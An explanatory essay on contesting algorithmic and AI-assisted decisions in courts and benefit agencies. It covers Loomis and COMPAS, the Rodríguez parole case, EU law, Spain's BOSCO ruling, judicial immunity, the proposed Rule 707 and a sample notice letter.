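The best-known American ruling is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors had charged Loomis with five offences, alleging that he drove the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges: trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. The plea agreement let the judge consider the three dismissed charges at sentencing.

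The pre-sentence report included Loomis's COMPAS scores, which are based on a defendant's criminal file and an interview. His scores were high for risk of pretrial reoffending, general reoffending and violent reoffending. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant for deciding whether to imprison someone or how harsh a sentence should be. The prosecutor urged the judge to use them anyway. The judge, Scott Horne, cited the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history on supervision when he ruled out probation. Horne imposed six years in prison and five years of supervision, against a maximum of seventeen and a half years.

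Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing on three due-process grounds: he couldn't check the accuracy of the scores because the company kept its method secret, the scores described groups when he had a right to an individual sentence, and they took his sex into account. His expert witness testified that a judge doesn't know how COMPAS compares a defendant with other people, or even whether those people come from Wisconsin. Judge Horne replied that he had used the scores to corroborate his own findings and would have given the same sentence without them.

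The state's highest court unanimously upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the questionnaire answers and see the scores, and that outside studies had tested the tool's accuracy. The court said scores based on groups would raise a due-process problem if they determined the sentence, but Horne had given other reasons for it. It accepted the use of sex because men reoffend more often on average, so a tool that ignored sex would misjudge both men and women.

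The court did attach conditions. A judge may not use the scores to decide how severe a sentence should be, and must explain which other factors support it. Every report containing the scores must also warn the judge that:

- the company keeps the weights secret;
- the scores describe groups and can't identify a particular high-risk person;
- some studies suggest that the tool may misclassify minority defendants;
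- nobody has validated it on Wisconsin's population;
- its developers did not design it for sentencing.

In separate opinions, Chief Justice Roggensack stressed that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it, and Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. Abrahamson also complained that the lawyers could tell the court little about how the tool works. According to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, which left the ruling in place without endorsing it.

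#### Whether warnings and discretion correct a wrong score

A judge can correct a wrong score only with a reason to doubt that particular score, but the warnings are the same in every report. Suppose a tool mislabels 300 of 1,000 defendants, and the warnings lead judges to reject a fifth of its labels without knowing which are wrong. They correct 60 mistakes and create 140 new ones, which raises the total from 300 to 380. Rejecting labels at random reduces errors only if the tool is wrong more than half the time.

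Real judges read the file and hear the lawyers, so they don't reject scores blindly. A general warning might prompt them to look harder and could justify giving every score less weight. But Loomis's report already contained a warning against using the scores to decide on prison, and Judge Horne still cited the scores in ruling out probation, the main alternative to prison.

The requirement to give other reasons is also weaker than it sounds. COMPAS draws on the defendant's criminal history, so a long record raises both the score and the judge's own estimate of risk. When the two agree, the judge may be counting the same record twice, and without the weights nobody can tell how much the record contributed to the score. An appeal court cannot test a judge's claim that the sentence would have been the same without the score.

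The result is defensible because Horne had serious reasons for a prison sentence apart from the scores, and judges before COMPAS relied on probation officers' hunches, which also come without a formula. Loomis's scores may also have been right. The reasoning behind the result fails mainly for people whose scores are wrong, because it assumes that checking the inputs is enough.

### Glenn Rodríguez and question 19

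Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017) describes a man who checked the inputs to his COMPAS score. Glenn Rodríguez had spent 26 years in prison in New York for taking part, at sixteen, in an armed robbery that left a car dealership employee dead. He had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction. In July 2016 the parole board refused to release him, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct.

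Rodríguez found that a staff member had answered "yes" to question 19, "Does this person appear to have notable disciplinary issues?" Given his record, the answer should have been "no". But the company kept the weights secret, so neither he nor the board could calculate how the mistake had affected his score.

He worked around this by asking other prisoners for their reports. One man's answers matched his except on question 19. Another prisoner's score had fallen from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale after staff changed that answer from "yes" to "no". This is strong evidence that the question mattered, but it doesn't prove what his own score should have been, because the effect of one answer might depend on the others.

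A rehabilitation coordinator agreed with Rodríguez and wrote that the answer should change. Nobody produced a new score, so he went before the board again in January 2017 with the old one. Publishing the formula would have made his argument easier but wouldn't have corrected the score. Someone also needed to be responsible for correcting the answer and rerunning the tool before the next hearing. New York's board was still using a version of COMPAS in 2023, when a law professor criticized its secrecy in an article publicized in Fordham Law's *Times Union* (2023).

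The company could have settled the question without revealing any weights by running the assessment again with "no" and reporting both scores. One rerun reveals very little about the formula, but someone with unlimited reruns could eventually reconstruct it, so a court might limit reruns to inputs that the person has some reason to dispute.

If a rerun isn't enough, a judge can issue a protective order, which lets the defence's lawyers and experts examine secret material but forbids them to share it. Washington Monthly reports that defendants can examine the source code of STRmix, a DNA analysis program that claimed 54% of the US market, on those terms. The developer of its rival TrueAllele argued that disclosure could ruin the company. STRmix's success suggests that some vendors can disclose their code and stay in business, though it doesn't prove that all can. When a federal judge ordered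 New York City to disclose the code of its own DNA program to one defendant, expert witnesses found an undisclosed function that was likely to help prosecutors.

### What European law requires

The EU Court of Justice has gone much further than Wisconsin. In February 2025 it decided case C-203/22, which began when a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer invoked the GDPR's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision and asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its assessment.

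The court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, because most people couldn't use it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is the information Rodríguez had to collect from other prisoners.

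A company can't refuse the request just by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much to disclose. The judges rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would endanger a business secret.

The ruling has two limits that matter in legal work. It concerns decisions that count as automated under Article 22, so an agency can argue that it doesn't apply where a person really made the decision. The GDPR also doesn't cover the police and criminal courts when they handle data for criminal justice. They fall under a separate directive with no equivalent right to be told a tool's logic, so a European defendant in Loomis's position could not simply cite this case.

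Article 86 of the AI Act fills part of the gap by giving people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from an organization that used a listed high-risk system to make a decision about them. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a person made the decision. National or EU law can create exceptions.

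Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the organization using it to interpret the output, and to supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and known risks. A court that doesn't get this information from its vendor will struggle to give a defendant the explanation that Article 86 requires.

For the listed uses, the July amendment postponed Article 13 to December 2, 2027. The date for Article 86 is less clear. The amendment appears to have left it at August 2, 2026, but postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. An agency could argue that nobody can use the right until those rules apply. Preparing the explanations now would be safer.

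#### The BOSCO source code

In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to give the source code of a program called BOSCO to Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government. Electricity companies use BOSCO to check whether a household qualifies for a discount on its bills. Civio had found that the program wrongly rejected some eligible people, and had spent years asking for the code. The lower courts had refused to order its release, citing intellectual property and security.

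The Supreme Court held that neither ground justified withholding the program's code. The state owned the program, so disclosure threatened no private company's business, and the program affected people's access to a social benefit. But this was a freedom-of-information case, and the court weighed the interests for this program only. It did not order agencies to publish all their code, and a vendor that owns its software would have a stronger objection to disclosure.

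BOSCO applies rules that people wrote, so it may not count as AI under the AI Act, but Spain's transparency law still applied to it. Reading the code can help an organization like Civio find a mistake that affects thousands of households, while a single applicant usually benefits more from seeing the income figure the program used.

### Remedies when a judge has relied on AI

Someone who finds an error in a ruling can ask the judge to correct it or appeal to a higher court, and both routes have worked. The two federal judges who issued error-filled orders in 2025 withdrew them after litigants complained. ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI* reports that a Georgia appeals court overturned a divorce decree because the trial judge's order relied on fake case law. In each case the litigants could point to an error in the text, which is easier than proving how the judge produced it.

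Suing the judge for damages doesn't work. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made*, describes Phillips v. Parlade, in which T. Matthew Phillips alleged that a state judge, Mari Parlade, had relied "wholly" on AI to decide his family court case. He argued that a ruling made without any human thought isn't a judicial act, so judicial immunity shouldn't apply. A federal court in Nevada dismissed the suit on August 12, 2026.

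American judges are immune unless their act was not judicial or they clearly had no jurisdiction at all. To decide whether an act is judicial, the federal court asked whether judges normally perform it, whether it took place in chambers, whether it concerned a pending case, and whether the dispute arose from dealing with the judge in an official capacity. Issuing a ruling in Phillips's case easily met this test, which depends on the kind of act and not on how much thought went into it.

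The case doesn't show that a judge let software decide. Berman notes that nothing in the decision supports the claim that Parlade used AI, and Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* points out that the court didn't rule on whether such use would be lawful. Phillips could still be right that delegating a whole ruling is improper, but a damages claim was the wrong way to establish it.

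Immunity makes disclosure more important because it leaves appeal as the main protection, and people can't appeal on a ground they don't know about. Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* reports a survey in which 60% of federal judges said they had used AI for judicial work. That figure includes harmless uses and single experiments. Still, a litigant who learns that AI summarized the motions has a reason to check whether the ruling answers every argument. Looking up the ruling's citations wouldn't reveal a missed argument.

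### The stalled federal rule on AI evidence

A separate problem arises when a party offers an AI tool's output as evidence at trial without an expert, for example when a police officer presents a facial recognition match without knowing how the system works. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires an expert who relies on AI to show that the method is reliable, but no rule clearly requires this when there is no expert. A proposed Rule 707 would have applied the expert standards to the machine's output in such cases.

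The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) received mixed comments on the proposal. Some commenters saw no problem yet to solve, while the American Civil Liberties Union and others said the problem was already occurring in criminal cases. At its meeting on May 7, 2026, the committee took no action on the published version and rewrote it. The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI reliably produced the evidence, and would require notice to the other side. If nobody can explain the process, the draft's commentary advises judges to usually exclude the output. They could make an exception if, for example, validation studies show a low error rate.

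The committee decided to consult technology experts in the fall before asking for public comment again. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version of Rule 707 was more than three years from taking effect. U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026), issued in August, covers two other evidence rules but not Rule 707. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

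Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) summarizes a different solution from Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt. The hearsay rule generally bars a witness from repeating in court what another person said. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI and use the existing framework to decide which ones to admit. The committee considers the current rule a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program.

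Neither proposal would have helped Loomis or Rodríguez. Even in federal court, the evidence rules mostly don't apply to bail and sentencing, and they don't bind parole boards. For those decisions, the protection has to come from the notice the court or agency gives the person.

### A notice for a benefits decision

The claimant in this letter is invented. The letter fits on one page and explains how different data would have changed the decision, an idea taken from the Court of Justice.

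> Northfield Benefits Office, October 12, 2026
>
> Dear Ana Reed,
>
> We plan to stop your housing benefit on December 1 because our records put your September income above the $2,000 limit. A computer program called IncomeCheck added up your wages and recommended this decision, and J. Ortiz, a member of our staff, made it. The program used two records. Hill Bakery reported paying you $1,450 in September, and Lake Cleaning reported paying you $780, for a total of $2,230. Without the Lake Cleaning payment, your income would be $1,450 and your benefit would continue. J. Ortiz opened both records and checked the total and the limit, but did not contact either employer or check when you did the work. If anything is wrong, you can call 555-0142, write to us or visit our office by November 12. You can explain in your own words. A payslip helps, but you don't need one. Someone other than J. Ortiz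 will look at your case and can change the decision. Your benefit will continue until they have decided. You can ask for free copies of the records, J. Ortiz's notes and the program's latest test results. Northfield Legal Aid can help you for free on 555-0177.

Suppose Ana left Lake Cleaning in July, the $780 was overdue pay for that work, and the benefit rules count wages in the month when someone earns them. IncomeCheck added correctly and the records Ortiz checked were genuine, so Ortiz had no reason to suspect a mistake, but Ana can see it as soon as she reads the letter.

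| What the letter tells Ana | What she can contest |
|---|---|
| The office used a program, and Ortiz made the decision | Whether the office may use the program for this, and whether Ortiz really decided |
| The two wage records | A wrong amount, a wrong month or another person's wages |
| The Lake Cleaning payment made the difference | Whether that payment counts, without arguing about the rest of the file |
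| What Ortiz checked and didn't check | A fact that nobody verified, or a review too thin for the decision |
| The deadline, the new reviewer and the continuing benefit | A late notice, a reviewer who isn't independent, or a payment stopped too early |
| The records, notes and test results | A known weakness in the program, usually with a lawyer's help |

The sentence about what Ortiz didn't check is the one an agency will most want to delete, because it reveals a gap in the review. But it also shows Ana where her knowledge is most useful. If the office finds the sentence embarrassing, it can have Ortiz check the dates instead of deleting it.

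The details an explanation should include depend on the tool. A defendant scored by a points-based tool should get a list of the facts it used and the points assigned to each, early enough before the bail hearing for a lawyer to check them. If the agency used a language model, it should rerun the file without the disputed record and report whether the result changes, since the model's own account of its reasons may not be true. A letter can't list every input to a tool with 130 questions, so it should list the most influential ones and offer the rest on request.

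An agency can test its letter before sending it. It can give volunteers the true facts about an invented claimant and a letter that contains one wrong record, then count how many find the mistake and know how to report it.

### People who never respond

Only 6% of people sued for debt in Los Angeles respond to the lawsuit. Suppose an office sends 1,000 people adverse decisions, and 40 of the decisions are wrong. If 6% of those 40 people challenge the decision and all of them win, notifying people would correct two or three mistakes. People with a good case may be more likely to respond, but even at five times that rate, it would correct only 12 and leave 28.

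Now suppose reviewers catch 80% of the mistakes before the letters go out. They correct 32 of the 40, and at the higher response rate the notice leads to corrections in two or three of the remaining eight. The notice still matters to those people, and it can reveal mistakes like Ana's that no reviewer would find in the file, but it can't replace the review.

People may not challenge a decision, even a wrong one, because the letter went to an old address, they don't read English well, or they are afraid of the agency. So an office should keep re-examining a random sample of unchallenged decisions. When a challenge like Ana's succeeds, the office should also look for other claimants whose late wages the program counted in the wrong month, and correct their decisions without waiting for them to write.
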